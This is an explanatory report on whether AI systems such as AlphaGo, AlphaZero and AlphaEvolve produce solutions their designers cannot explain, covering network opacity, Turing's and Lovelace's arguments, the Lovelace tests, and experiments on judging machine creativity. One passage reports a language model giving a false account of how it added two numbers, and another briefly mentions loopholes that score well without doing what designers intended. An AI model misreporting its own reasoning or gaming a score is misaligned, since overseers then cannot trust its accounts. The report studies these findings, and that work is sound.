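# Unexplained machine solutions: whether AI systems produce brilliant ideas that their designers cannot explain, and how people come to understand them

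## What it means that nobody can explain a machine's solution

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, played the board game Go against the champion Lee Sedol. On the 37th move of the second game, it placed a stone in such an odd position that professional commentators thought it was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, that stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win, as DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, recounts in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026).

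"Move 37" has since become shorthand for a wider kind of event, in which a machine produces a move, a design or a proof that works and nobody, including the people who built the machine, can say why. Such events raise several puzzles, because "explain" means different things to an engineer, a Go player and a teacher, and because the machine can be hard to understand when its answer is easy, or the reverse.

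### How a learned network comes about

A learned network's behaviour depends on a great many numbers, called parameters or weights, and no person picks their values. A programmer therefore can't trace the network's behaviour to a responsible line of code, as they could if a payroll program docked someone's wages.

The designers choose the network's structure (layers of simple units, each turning many incoming numbers into one outgoing number), the data, and a formula that scores the output. Training then sets the network's parameters, which start out random. The training program feeds in an example, compares the network's output with the wanted one, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many thousands or millions of times. AlexNet, a well-known network for labelling photographs, has more than 60 million parameters. The computer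 scientist Jason Yosinski told Nautilus, in *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* (2016), that understanding the network would mean having some understanding of all of them.

The designers of an AI system can print out every parameter and replay every step of arithmetic, but they can't follow the computation. "Opacity" here means that the record is complete but people cannot read it. The designers know how they made the system but not how it reaches its answers. Nine years after the *Nautilus* article, developers were still describing their own products this way. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that the company designs the rules of training but not the behaviours that result, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) calls the strategies that its models learn inscrutable to the developers. Both pieces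 introduce research on reading networks, so the companies had some reason to stress the difficulty. But the details support what they say. Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand what their tools showed for a prompt of a few dozen words, and the tools captured only a fraction of the computation.

### Search and self-play

AlphaGo combined a network with a search. Game programs have long paired an evaluation function, which scores a position, with a search, which examines possible continuations before choosing a move; Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, traces the pairing to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. The older style of search tries every move and looks as far ahead as time allows. Go has around 10^170 possible positions, and from 2006 its programmers turned to Monte Carlo tree search, which samples some lines of play and deliberately skips others. In AlphaGo Zero, a successor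 to AlphaGo, the network takes in a position and estimates the chance of winning, and it also gives each move a probability, called "prior" because it comes before any search. The search then plays out a series of imagined lines, at each step following the move with the highest value of *Q* + *U*. *Q* is the average winning estimate found so far beyond that move. *U* is a bonus proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), where *P* is the prior probability and *N* counts how often the search has already tried the move. The search therefore tries moves with a high prior early, but their bonus shrinks with each visit, so it can also try less likely moves. If the positions beyond one of these score well, the search keeps returning to it. After 1,600 lines, which take about 0.4 seconds, the program chooses its move by how often the search visited each one, so a move that the network at first rated improbable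 can still be chosen.

Self-play is training in which a system improves by playing games against versions of itself. The AlphaGo of 2016 learned first from the games of human experts and only then from games against itself. AlphaGo Zero had nothing but the rules and random parameters to begin with, and Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, set out the loop. The program plays a whole game against itself, searching before every move. The rules decide the winner, recorded as *z* = +1 or −1. Training then adjusts the parameters *θ* to make this quantity smaller:

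*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − *π* · log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖²

Here *v* is the network's forecast of the result, *p* its list of move probabilities and *π* the probabilities that the search arrived at; the last term only keeps the parameters from growing too large. Training improves the network's forecast of the winner and teaches it to predict at once what the search needed 1,600 tries to find. A better network makes the search stronger, which gives the network better targets in the next round. After three days and 4.9 million games, the program beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. The formula has no term for territory, shape or any other idea that a Go teacher would use, so the designers cannot look up the idea behind a move in their own work.

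### What people want when they want an explanation

A journalist who asks DeepMind to explain move 37 may want a *process explanation*, an account of what inside the system caused it to produce this output. OpenAI's researchers produced one for a very small task. They trained a network in which most connections are absent, and found the handful of parts that close a piece of quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Those parts still did the task when the researchers removed the rest of the network, and the network failed at it when they cut the parts' few connections. OpenAI's page on this work reports nothing close to such an explanation for a system as capable as the leading ones.

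A Go player would more likely want a *solution explanation*, an account of why the output works in the terms of its own field. For a move in Go, that means explaining what the stone threatens, what it protects, and why the obvious reply fails. Hassabis's remark that the stone was useful later is not such an explanation, because it leaves out what anyone could have seen on the board at move 37.

A teacher wants even more, a *transferable principle*, which is a general lesson drawn from the solution that lets someone solve new cases. The CERN physicist Vincenzo Innocente wanted something similar. He complained in Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* that sorting cats from dogs does not satisfy a scientist, who wants to be able to state the difference.

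Even for a primary-school sum, a machine can correctly explain why its answer is right while giving a false account of how it reached it. Anthropic's researchers traced how one of their language models adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the size of the answer, another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes carrying the one. This is a good solution explanation, because it shows why 95 is right and gives a method that works for other sums, but it is a false process explanation. A fluent account from the machine may therefore teach a pupil a great deal and still be useless to someone who needs to know what the machine did.

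It also matters who cannot explain the solution. An engineer who plays Go as an amateur could not explain many of the moves of human professionals, so it is not surprising if AlphaGo's designers lack a solution explanation. It is more striking when the best players in the world cannot find one either, even with time and the full game record. Process explanations are different, because the people who built the machine are the ones most expected to have them. Even so, machines are less unusual in this respect than they seem. Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher quoted in the same *Scientific American* article, points out that people trust their brains all the time without knowing how they work. A Go professional can usually say something about why her moves are good, but she cannot give a process explanation of them.

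### Opaque systems and opaque solutions

Since the system and its solution are separate things, either can be opaque without the other.

| | People can follow the answer | People cannot follow the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **People can follow the program** | Eureqa's equations for a set of pendulums | A chess move from the Stockfish of 2016 |
| **People cannot follow the program** | AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying matrices | Move 37, on the day AlphaGo played it |

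Eureqa, which Hod Lipson and Michael Schmidt introduced in 2009, starts from random combinations of simple mathematical pieces such as plus, minus and sine, and changes them by trial and error until they fit the data. It found laws of Newtonian physics from observations of pendulums. A physicist can read both the procedure and the resulting models, which, Lipson told *Scientific American*, usually have about a dozen parameters.

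Stockfish is a chess program, and its 2016 version contained no learned network. It scored positions by adding up features that people had written down, such as material, pawn structure and the safety of the king. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, report that it searched 70 million positions a second, or some four billion in the minute it had for each move in their matches. A programmer can check any one of those steps, but there are too many for anyone to read them all. An endgame tablebase, a complete stored list of the right moves for positions with only a few pieces left, is a purer case of a solution that is simple to check at any point but too long to read. Silver and colleagues' own program, AlphaZero, searched just 80 thousand positions a second and still beat Stockfish without losing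 a game. It needed far less search because it relied on a network trained by self-play, but that network is too tangled for anyone to read.

AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that uses language models to write and improve computer code, is the opposite case. Hassabis credits it with a new way to multiply matrices, the grids of numbers on which nearly all modern neural networks run. No one can explain in detail why the language models produced that code. But the result is a list of additions and multiplications that a mathematician can check with ordinary algebra, though she might confirm every line and still not see why the method saves work.

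Inspecting Stockfish's program would not help anyone understand its move, because the program is already open, and a mathematician can study AlphaEvolve's method without inspecting the system that produced it. A solution's place in the grid can also change. Move 37, for example, belongs in the left-hand column as soon as Go players can explain why it was good.

People can verify that a solution is correct, or that it works, whether or not they understand it. In a *Scientific American* article, Andrea Vedaldi, a computer scientist at Oxford, imagined a network trained on old mammograms that finds signs of coming breast cancer that no doctor knows about. Later diagnoses could show that its predictions are accurate, but the patients would still not know what their risk factor was. The gap between verification and understanding is widest for formal proofs in mathematics, which a small program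 can check line by line. Michael Tyka, a biophysicist at Google, complained in the same article that the knowledge "gets baked into the network, rather than into us".

People also tend to verify that a system is strong when they should be verifying a particular move. The 100–0 result shows that AlphaGo Zero is a very strong player, but strong players often win games in spite of bad moves, so the result doesn't show that any particular move was good.

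### Creative, and new to whom

From here on, this report uses the definition of creativity given by the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. Her essay *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010) defines it as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable. She treats creativity as a matter of degree, and asks how creative an idea is and in what way. "Brilliant" can describe ideas at the top of that scale.

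In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) calls an idea P-creative (P for psychological) if it is new to whoever produced it, and H-creative (H for historical) if nobody has ever had it before. AlphaGo Zero's training illustrates the difference. About ten hours in, the corner sequence the program favoured included a weak move, so it had little value even if it was new. During training, the program also discovered five corner sequences that human professionals already used, which were valuable but new only to the program. It eventually settled on variations that, according to Silver and colleagues, nobody had known, and only these could be H-creative.

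"Surprising" has several meanings too. An idea may be improbable, like an outsider winning a horse race. It may fit a familiar style of thinking in a way that no one had noticed. Or it may seem impossible until someone comes up with it. In each case, the surprise depends on what the audience understands, so opacity could affect whether an idea counts as surprising. Value is easier to judge in Go, where each game has a winner, than in painting. Boden thinks many disagreements about creativity are really about value.

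People have long objected that computers can do only what they are programmed to do, so any creativity belongs to the programmer. Boden replies that a program does limit what a computer can do, but that programmers cannot always predict the results; if they could, they would never have bugs. She cites AARON, a drawing program whose author, Harold Cohen, rated it a better colourist than himself. This answers the claim that computers cannot produce anything new, but she leaves the question of whether a machine could "really" be creative to philosophy.

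### Two claims

This section examines the claims that machines produce brilliant solutions their designers cannot explain, and that opacity by itself makes novel outputs look creative. If the second claim is true, it weakens the evidence for the first, because much of that evidence consists of experts saying how impressed they were, and some of their admiration would be only bafflement.

In Google's *8 years later*, Lee Sedol remembers being amazed by how brilliantly AlphaGo played. He reasons that because Go has so many possible positions, the program has to be creative and "not just calculative". The number of positions does prove that no program can try them all, but it doesn't show what AlphaGo did instead. AlphaGo followed a network's guesses with a sampled search, which is still calculation, though very selective.

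However, knowing how a program works evidently doesn't always stop its moves from seeming creative. Plaat wrote game programs as a student and knew their two-part design thoroughly, but still found that their actions seemed "new, and even creative, at times". Boden tells of Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, who thought one combination by the chess computer Deep Blue was so unlike a computer's play that he accused its makers of cheating. Neither case involved a learned network that its makers couldn't read. But the particular moves may have been as hard to follow as Stockfish's, and two anecdotes aren't enough to separate the effect of not understanding a system from the effect of not understanding its answer.

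Experiments can test the second claim better, by showing people the same work and varying only what they learn about how it was made. Philosophical argument has to come first, to work out what counts as "creative", though it cannot show what any machine has done. Game records are unusually good evidence on the first claim, because games are scored and experts often judge a move before anyone knows how the game will end. These records need to be read alongside cases in which a strange solution turned out to be a fault, or a loophole that scored well without doing what the designers wanted, because an error and a brilliant idea can look the same at first.

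Researchers test an explanation of how a machine reached its solution by examining the inside of its network. Teaching trials, in which people study the machine's answers and then face new problems without it, test whether a solution contains a principle that people can apply elsewhere. Discoveries in science and engineering show whether any of this holds outside games, in fields where testing a result in the laboratory may take years. Machine-checked proofs leave almost no doubt that a result is correct, so they show most clearly how much people can still fail to understand when they know only that it is correct.

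## Whether being unexplained makes a solution creative

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published a translation of an article about the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but nobody ever finished building. She added long notes, and one of them, Note G, contains the best-known argument against creative machines. She wrote that the Engine could not "originate" anything, but could carry out any task that people knew how to instruct it to do.

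Lovelace's remark contains two claims, that people know how to get the machine's result and that the idea is therefore theirs and not the machine's. The first claim is false for a learned network, because its designers do not know how it reaches its answers. People who find a machine's solution creative because nobody can explain it are assuming that the second claim is then false too.

### Turing's replies to Lovelace

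Turing (1950) took up Lovelace's remark in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper behind the Turing test, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by conversing with both. He agreed that Lovelace had no evidence that the machines of her time could originate anything, but argued that she had not shown that no machine could. He added that the Analytical Engine was universal, so with enough storage and speed a programmer could make it imitate any other digital machine. If any digital machine can originate something, then the Analytical Engine could have done so too.

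Some critics say that a machine never does anything really new. Turing asked who could be certain that their original work had not simply grown from a seed planted by teaching, or followed from well-known general principles. If "original" means owing nothing to one's training, people may not be original either, though this doesn't show that machines are.

Turing's most famous reply was that machines surprised him "with great frequency". He admitted that this was because he calculated in a hurry or assumed without checking that two voltages were equal. A more careful engineer would not have been surprised, so the machine deserves no credit for that. Turing's better argument was that philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume that anyone who learns a fact immediately grasps everything that follows from it. Nobody does, so a machine that only works out consequences can still produce results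 that are new to its programmer. But so can a pocket calculator, and nobody calls it creative to multiply two long numbers.

Near the end of the paper, Turing described the teacher of a learning machine in a way that nearly fits AlphaGo's designers. The teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though he may still predict the machine's behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer tries to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Given this difference, Turing thought it strange to insist that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do.

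That refutes Lovelace's claim about knowledge, at least for learning machines, but it weakens her claim about credit much less, as Turing's next remarks show. He wrote that most of the programs people could put into a machine would make it do things that they couldn't make sense of or would regard as random. He suggested that intelligent behaviour departs only slightly from strict routine and stops short of randomness. So in his account, behaviour that nobody understands is very common, and being unexplained isn't enough to make it impressive.

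### Intelligence as an "emotional concept"

Turing had come much closer to the opacity claim two years earlier, in a report called "Intelligent Machinery". He wrote that how intelligent we consider something depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. When we can explain and predict its behaviour, or when there seems to be little plan behind it, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence". So two people could watch the same chess machine and disagree about whether it is intelligent only because one of them has worked out its rules.

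People are tempted to see intelligence in unexplained behaviour only if it also looks purposeful. Few people could explain either radio static or a Go move that seems misplaced and later decides the game, but only the move looks purposeful.

Turing's remark describes how people judge, and scholars disagree over whether he thought such judgements were sound. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot (2022) discusses two rivals to her own view in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*. Peter Millican reads the remark as a warning against prejudice, and Bernardo Gonçalves thinks Turing had in mind only people's hostility to the idea of an "electronic brain". Proudfoot thinks he meant that our response is part of the concept of intelligence. Philosophers call such concepts response-dependent. Colour is a common example, since on this view a thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal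 light.

In support, she points out that the outcome of the Turing test depends entirely on whether the questioner imagines intelligence in the machine, which would be odd if Turing thought that imagining it was simply a mistake. Her version of his criterion is that a computer is intelligent if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average questioner in a conversation on any topic. She finds a parallel criterion for origination, under which a computer is the ultimate origin of its actions if it appears so to average educators while they teach it to generalise from experience. Educators normally know little about what happens inside the machine.

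On Proudfoot's reading, not knowing how a machine works plays a part in judging whether it originates anything, but it isn't enough. The Turing test hides the machine and compares it with a person, so a questioner who tends to see minds everywhere is equally generous to both. Turing knew about that tendency, having felt that he was pitting his wits against something alive when he played chess against a "paper machine", a person carrying out a program by hand. A commentator amazed by a machine's move in Go has none of the test's safeguards. Proudfoot also treats both criteria as sufficient but not necessary, so a machine that has met one keeps its status when somebody later works out how it operates.

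In a 1951 radio talk, which Proudfoot quotes, Turing said he would be inclined to say that a machine had originated something if its program led it to do something interesting that the programmers had not anticipated. The result has to be both interesting and unanticipated, and "interesting" already covers much of what Boden means by "valuable".

### The Lovelace Test

In 2001, three researchers proposed a test in which the designer's inability to explain the output is an explicit requirement. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, complained that the Turing test encourages tricksters. Programmers write shallow programs to fool the judges, and know perfectly well that they are doing so. A better test, they thought, would depend on what the programmer knows. The computer scientist Mark Riedl, in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial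 Creativity and Intelligence* (2014), gives its conditions. An artificial agent passes if and only if:

1. it produces an output;
2. the output results from processes that the agent can repeat, and is not a fluke hardware error;
3. the designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the agent produced it.

If a stray particle flips a bit in a chess computer's memory and the computer then plays a wonderful move, the move doesn't count, because the computer can't repeat the process that produced it. The clause about someone with the designer's knowledge and resources excludes machines that are unexplained only because their designers died, lost their notes or never looked for an explanation.

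The test requires that the designer be unable to give a process explanation. Whether anyone can give a solution explanation is irrelevant, which is peculiar in a test of creativity. A learned network might pass with an obvious recapture that any beginner would understand, while a move by the 2016 version of Stockfish might baffle every grandmaster and still fail, because the programmers can account for every step that produced it.

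The test also leaves open how detailed an explanation has to be. When a Go program with a learned network plays a surprising move, its designers can say that training favoured choices that win, that the search examined this move more than the others, and that the program therefore played it. But the same is true of every other move the program has played, including the bad ones. The designers can also replay all the arithmetic, which is specific to this move, but no human could take it in. In 2016, they could not say what the relevant parts of the network were responding to on the board.

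A scrambling function is a program that turns any number into another that looks unrelated to it. Turing wrote something similar for the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage. A user typed in a sixteen-figure number and got another back within two seconds, and Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the next one. The program could repeat its processes exactly, and presumably even Turing had to run it (or do the same sums by hand) to find out its reply. But he knew what every step was for, and nobody would call the replies creative.

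An untrained network is a harder case for the test. AlphaGo Zero's network, for example, had random parameters before its first game. Such a network will prefer the same poor move every time it is given the same position. Nobody can say what its parts are responding to, because they have not learned to respond to anything in particular.

| What counts as an explanation | Surprising Go move | Scrambled number | Untrained network's move |
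|---|---|---|---|
| A general account of how the program works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| A replay of every step | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| An account of what the relevant parts were doing | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| A way to predict the output without running the program | Passes | Passes | Passes |

No row of the table counts only the Go move as creative. If the standard for explanation is low, the designers can explain every program's move, so none qualifies. If the standard is high enough that the Go move counts as unexplained, so does the untrained network's useless move. The designers could explain that move by saying that the network's parameters are random, but this is exactly as informative as explaining the Go move by saying that the parameters came from training.

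Riedl reports the opposite criticism, that no machine can ever pass, because anyone with the resources to build the agent could also explain its output given enough time. The criticism includes learning systems, on the grounds that one can work out what data would produce that output. This sets a low bar for explanation. People can build a training procedure without knowing what it will produce, and can know which examples shaped a network without knowing what the network does with them. But the point about time is a good one, because if researchers take ten years to work out what led to a move, it isn't clear whether the program passed for ten years and then failed, or never passed.

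One could repair the test by also requiring the output to be creative in the ordinary sense. Riedl describes the original test as requiring a system to originate a creative concept or work of art. The untrained network would then fail because its move is bad. The explanation condition would no longer help identify creative outputs, and would only determine whether the machine or its designer gets the credit for them.

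### Lovelace 2.0

Riedl dropped the explanation condition in his Lovelace 2.0 Test. A human evaluator chooses a type of artefact and any number of constraints that can be expressed in ordinary language. One of his examples is a love story in which aliens abduct the boy, and the girl and a talking cat have to save the world. The agent passes if the evaluator is satisfied that the result is of the chosen type and meets the constraints. A referee can veto demands that would be unrealistic for an average person.

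To compare systems, each evaluator starts with one constraint and adds another each time the agent succeeds. If the agent first fails a test from evaluator *i* on test number *n*ᵢ, and there are |*H*| evaluators, its score is Σ*n*ᵢ/|*H*|. Riedl calls this the mean number of challenges passed, but the formula also includes the failed one. An agent that first fails on the fourth, sixth and eighth tests from three evaluators scores 6, though it passed an average of five tests per evaluator.

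Someone could actually run this test, and designers gain nothing by claiming not to understand their product. *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, calls the original Lovelace Test "rather abstract" and notes that the new one needs a massive amount of human work. The larger problem is that the new test measures something more modest than brilliance. Evaluators ignore aesthetic quality, and the artefact need only be as good as an unskilled person could manage. In 2014, Riedl could say that no story generator passed, but today's chatbots will write the talking-cat story on request. The test doesn't cover a Go program's surprising move, because people admire the move as something nobody had thought to ask for.

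### Whether an explained idea can still be creative

The untrained network shows that being unexplained is not sufficient for creativity. Human ideas suggest that it is not necessary either, since many good ones are easy to explain. Psychologists have long given people a candle, a book of matches and a box of tacks, and asked them to fix the lit candle to a wall. Few people find the answer, which is to tack the box to the wall and use it as a shelf. The idea is clever even though its explanation is obvious once one hears it.

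Boden defines a creative idea as one that is new, surprising and valuable, so an idea can still be creative after someone explains the process that produced it. This kind of explanation seems more threatening because it might reduce the idea to a series of steps that aren't clever, but Boden has spent much of her career using computer models to explain human creativity. If an idea had to be unexplained to be creative, a composer's best tune would stop being creative once a neuroscientist traced how she came to write it, even though the tune hadn't changed.

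A defender of the Lovelace Test can reply that composers have no designers, whereas explaining a machine's work shows that its designers deserve the credit. This is sometimes right. If a program prints a sonnet that its author typed in beforehand, the explanation shows that the author wrote the sonnet. But most explanations don't show that someone already had the idea. A teacher may know exactly how her pupil arrived at a proof without having thought of the proof herself. Similarly, AlphaGo's engineers might one day fully explain a move that none of them could have found.

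Credit therefore depends on whether the designers supplied the idea. The Lovelace Test uses their inability to explain the output as a sign that they didn't. This is plausible because designers who know every step of a program have often supplied the idea too. But it fails for the scrambling function, whose author knows every step and still has no particular reply in mind, and it would fail for any learned network that researchers managed to explain.

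### Purposes, audiences and animals

Some philosophers think that being new, surprising and valuable is not enough to make something creative. One of them, Berys Gaut, holds that creativity belongs to agents, who must make the new and valuable thing with a purpose and with some understanding and judgement. A landslide can leave a beautiful pattern that is new and impossible to predict, but people don't call the landslide creative. On Gaut's view, whether a machine is creative therefore depends on whether it has aims and understands anything, not on whether anyone can explain its output. AlphaGo compares moves and rejects the worse ones, which looks a little like judgement, but its designers gave it its only aim and it cannot adopt another.

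The Harvard philosopher Sean Kelly gives more weight to the audience. In a 2019 essay for *MIT Technology Review*, he argued that the greatest creative achievements change a community's standards, as Arnold Schoenberg's did in music, and that it is up to human beings to accept such changes. If he is right, opacity should be a handicap, because people can hardly take a new standard from a work that makes no sense to them. But Go players adopted some of AlphaGo's play before they agreed on why it worked. Kelly could answer that they changed their minds about how to win, not about what counts as winning, so AlphaGo did not change the kind of standard he means. That distinction is fair, but it would also exclude most of the human Go players whom other professionals call creative.

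Psychologists who study animals at least have methods for investigating understanding. In *Insightful artificial intelligence* (2021), Marta Halina, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, applied their standards to AlphaGo. These psychologists use "insight" to mean that a complete solution appears suddenly and without trial and error. Halina describes a raven that faced food hanging from a long string. After a few pecks, it pulled up a length of string, stepped on it, reached down for more, and repeated this without a mistake until it had the food. Researchers usually explain such behaviour by saying that the animal can try out actions in its head, and that it understands general properties of things, such as weight and rigidity, well enough to use them in unfamiliar situations.

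Halina thinks AlphaGo has something like the first of these. It can evaluate a line of play it has never encountered because its search tries out moves before it plays one. But it has nothing like a general understanding. Its input can only describe a 19 × 19 board under Chinese rules, with a fixed 7.5-point compensation for the player who moves second. Tibetan Go gives extra points for occupying all four corners of the board. A human player can adapt to that after hearing the rule, but AlphaGo cannot. Halina concludes that it lacks the kind of insight found in people and other animals.

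Halina nevertheless credits AlphaGo with what Boden calls transformational creativity, which changes the space of ideas in which people think about a problem. Boden's other two kinds of creativity combine familiar ideas in new ways or explore an existing space. A Go proverb calls the second line "the route to defeat", but AlphaGo repeatedly played there and won. Halina suggests that human players may have overlooked such moves because of functional fixedness, which also stops people from seeing that a tack box can serve as a shelf.

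This verdict is open to some doubt. AlphaGo left the rules of Go alone, so one could say that it only explored the existing space of legal moves very thoroughly. Boden defines a conceptual space as a disciplined way of thinking that some social group knows and values. This favours Halina, because AlphaGo did upset the way Go players think. But that change took place in the players rather than in the machine. AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games, so it had no Go proverbs to overcome.

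It is also unclear why a lack of general understanding should count against a particular move. A great composer might be hopeless at everything except music, and her symphonies would be no worse for it. Halina's standard is better suited to deciding what kind of mind AlphaGo resembles than whether one of its moves was creative, and she keeps the two questions separate. She reaches a favourable answer on creativity after describing in some detail how the program works, so ignorance of its general method was clearly not what impressed her.

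### When people withdraw the word

Many people are impressed by what a machine does, but decide that it wasn't intelligent after all once they learn how it does it. Researchers call this the AI effect, and Turing had already noticed it in 1950. He wrote that when someone describes the method a machine could use for a task, people find that the method "is really rather base". In a broadcast two years later, he imagined people conceding that a machine could do all that but adding, "I wouldn't call it thinking".

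The AI effect is the logical converse of the opacity claim, which holds that whatever nobody can explain is creative. Under the AI effect, people deny that anything they can explain is creative, which amounts to saying that everything creative is unexplained. Someone who accepts both uses "creative" to mean "unexplained", and so learns nothing about a machine by calling it creative.

However, withdrawing credit is not always a sign of prejudice. In 2002, a crow at Oxford named Betty became famous after another crow flew off with the hooked wire she needed to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. She bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used that instead. Researchers thought she might understand what hooks are for. But she sometimes bent a wire and then tried to use the wrong end, and in 2016 other researchers reported that crows of her species make hooked tools in the wild.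 According to Halina, it is still unsettled whether this is a fixed routine or something more flexible. Scientists had good reason to become less confident about Betty's insight, and prejudice against machines can't explain why they did.

The original praise for Betty assumed that hook-making was new to her, and they later learned that it wasn't. Similar discoveries can count against a machine. A program that seemed to hold a witty conversation might turn out to contain an enormous list of stored replies, in which case the wit belonged to whoever wrote them. A program's brilliant chess move might come from a book of openings. People would also think less of a human player who had memorised the move, which suggests that they apply the same standard to humans and machines.

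People had long believed that good chess required general intelligence. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, largely through fast search and stored expert knowledge, they were right to conclude that chess skill is weaker evidence of general intelligence than they had thought. But they had no reason to think less of any particular move, because a combination that was new, surprising and sound remained so after they learned about the search.

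Thinking less of a machine once its method is explained becomes a bias when the details of the method make no difference. Turing described this in a parenthesis, remarking that people look down on the method "whatever it may be, for it must be mechanical". Someone who reasons this way learns nothing from the explanation, because any explanation would have had the same effect. One way to test for this bias is to ask people in advance which discoveries about a machine would lower their opinion of it, and whether they would judge a person in the same way. If they say that a stored answer would matter but a search through alternatives would not, a later change of mind deserves to be taken seriously. If they can't name any method that would leave their opinion intact, they had made up their minds before anyone examined the machine.

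## Experiments on how people judge machine creativity

In *The man behind the curtain*, Mumford and Ventura (2015) asked 138 people what a computer program would have to do to convince them that it, and not its programmer, was being creative. One respondent wanted it to create programs of its own that are "beyond human comprehension", while another wanted it to show its steps.

The respondents were 75 users of the website Reddit, 26 software engineers, and 37 computer science professors and graduate students. They also rated, from 0 to 10, whether computers are already capable of creativity. The software engineers, who write programs for a living, were remarkably confident that they are, and the academics were somewhat more sceptical than the other two groups. This doesn't fit the idea that people call programs creative mainly because they don't know how programs work, since the Reddit users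 should then have given the highest ratings. But these were opinions about computers in general, and people may judge a particular piece of work differently.

### A program with a person inside

Mumford and Ventura also ran an experiment in which they told 35 people that a creative artificial intelligence would make analogies for them. They randomly assigned each person to try one version or all three. In one version, participants pressed a button and got a random analogy. In another, they chose two nouns from short lists, and in the most open version they could type in any two concepts.

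The experiment used a person instead of artificial intelligence. This person wrote the analogies for the button and the lists in advance (for example, cats are like lawnmowers because they are "temperamental and destructive"), then sat behind a partition and answered whatever participants typed.

Participants divided the credit on a scale from 1, all to the programmer, to 5, all to the program. The average rose from 2.25 for the button to 2.46 for the lists and 3.1, about an even split, for free typing. But Mumford and Ventura don't say how widely the answers varied, and 35 people is not many for three versions. More importantly, they varied how flexible the program seemed, not what people knew about how it worked, since everyone heard the same false story. A program that can answer any request really is more capable than one that can't.

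Their notes on participants' behavior are more relevant to opacity. Several technically minded participants made harder and harder requests, trying to find a template. They were impressed if they could not find a pattern, but unconvinced if they could imagine a clear process behind the answers. Everyone who got the same analogy twice rated the system's creativity as low.

These observations fit the idea that a machine seems creative until people work out its method, but they can't show whether not knowing the method is what impressed anyone. The people who noticed a repeat were right to mark the program down, because it was drawing on a stored list, and looking for patterns is a sensible way to check for stored answers.

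### Watching the work and learning the method

Researchers who build creative software have long worried that explaining it will spoil the effect. Jordanous (2015), in *Four PPPPerspectives on Computational Creativity*, compares this to a magic trick, which is less impressive once you know how it is done. She cites a thought experiment about two image-making programs designed to be uncreative. People might rate the images highly and then change their minds on learning how the programs work. This is plausible, but a thought experiment can't show how many people would change their minds, or by how much.

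In *Creativity Versus the Perception of Creativity in Computational Systems*, Colton (2008) discussed The Painting Fool, a program he built to simulate painting. He thought that too little information would leave people unable to understand what the software was doing, while too much would strengthen their impression that it only followed instructions. He therefore described the program in general terms, as having skill, appreciation and imagination, and published videos of it adding one stroke at a time. He believed that people valued the paintings more when they could watch them being made, but said that his evidence was anecdotal.

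Two later laboratory experiments with drawing robots, one with 30 people and one with 60, support his view about watching. According to Aalto University's *Is AI truly creative*, participants scored drawings for creativity first from the finished drawings alone, then after watching the lines appear without seeing the robot, and finally after seeing the robot at work as well. The scores rose significantly as participants saw more, but the robot's shape made no significant difference. Christian Guckelsberger, the senior author, said that as far as he knew, nobody had previously studied the effects of seeing the product, the process and the producer separately.

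This result is little evidence against the magic-trick theory, because watching a robot draw teaches people little about how it works. Similarly, seeing AlphaGo's stone placed on the board didn't show anyone why AlphaGo had chosen the move. The participants may have read effort or intention into the robot's movements without understanding its program any better. The most revealing stage also came last, so some of the increase may be due to familiarity.

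An example from Mumford and Ventura shows why the difference matters. A program can evolve a copy of the *Mona Lisa* by making random changes and keeping those that bring the picture closer, pixel by pixel, to a stored photograph. Mumford and Ventura expect that people who watched the painting take shape would credit the program with some intelligence and creativity, and that people who learned the method would be disappointed. Both groups would know more about the process than someone who saw only the finished picture, but their opinions would move in opposite directions.

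### Why a machine label lowers the score

People often think less of a picture when they are told that a machine made it. Messingschlager and Appel (2023), in *Mind ascribed to AI and the appreciation of AI-generated art*, investigated why they do in two experiments, with 176 and 381 participants. Their explanation is that people think less of the art because they ascribe less mind to AI than to a human artist, meaning less ability to act and to have experiences. Most people can't explain how an image generator works, so their lower opinion of its pictures suggests that being unexplained isn't enough to make a machine's work look creative.

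Experts may react similarly. In *Erroneous AI-classification Systems Produce Creative Design Ideas, Predicting Level of Innovation Value*, a preprint that was not peer reviewed, Hoorn (2022) took 20 mistakes made by the photo app on a Samsung phone, such as labelling a circuit board as a fashion bag, and presented them as early design ideas to 40 teachers and researchers at a leading design school in Hong Kong. One group believed that the ideas came from a student called Sam, and the other that they came from a creative AI called Sam. One designer, on seeing a rubbish bin that the app had taken for a food dispenser, said, "This person has funny ideas!" The designers saw merit in many of the ideas under either label, but somewhat preferred those they attributed to a human.

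The machine label changes who or what people believe they are judging, but not how mysterious the process is. The designers could not explain how a student would have thought of the food dispenser either. A stronger prejudice against machines could therefore be hiding an opacity effect in these experiments. Still, the results make it hard to believe that people will admire any machine's work merely because they can't explain it. They fit better with Turing's remark that people imagine intelligence only where they also see signs of a plan.

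### The Lovelace effect

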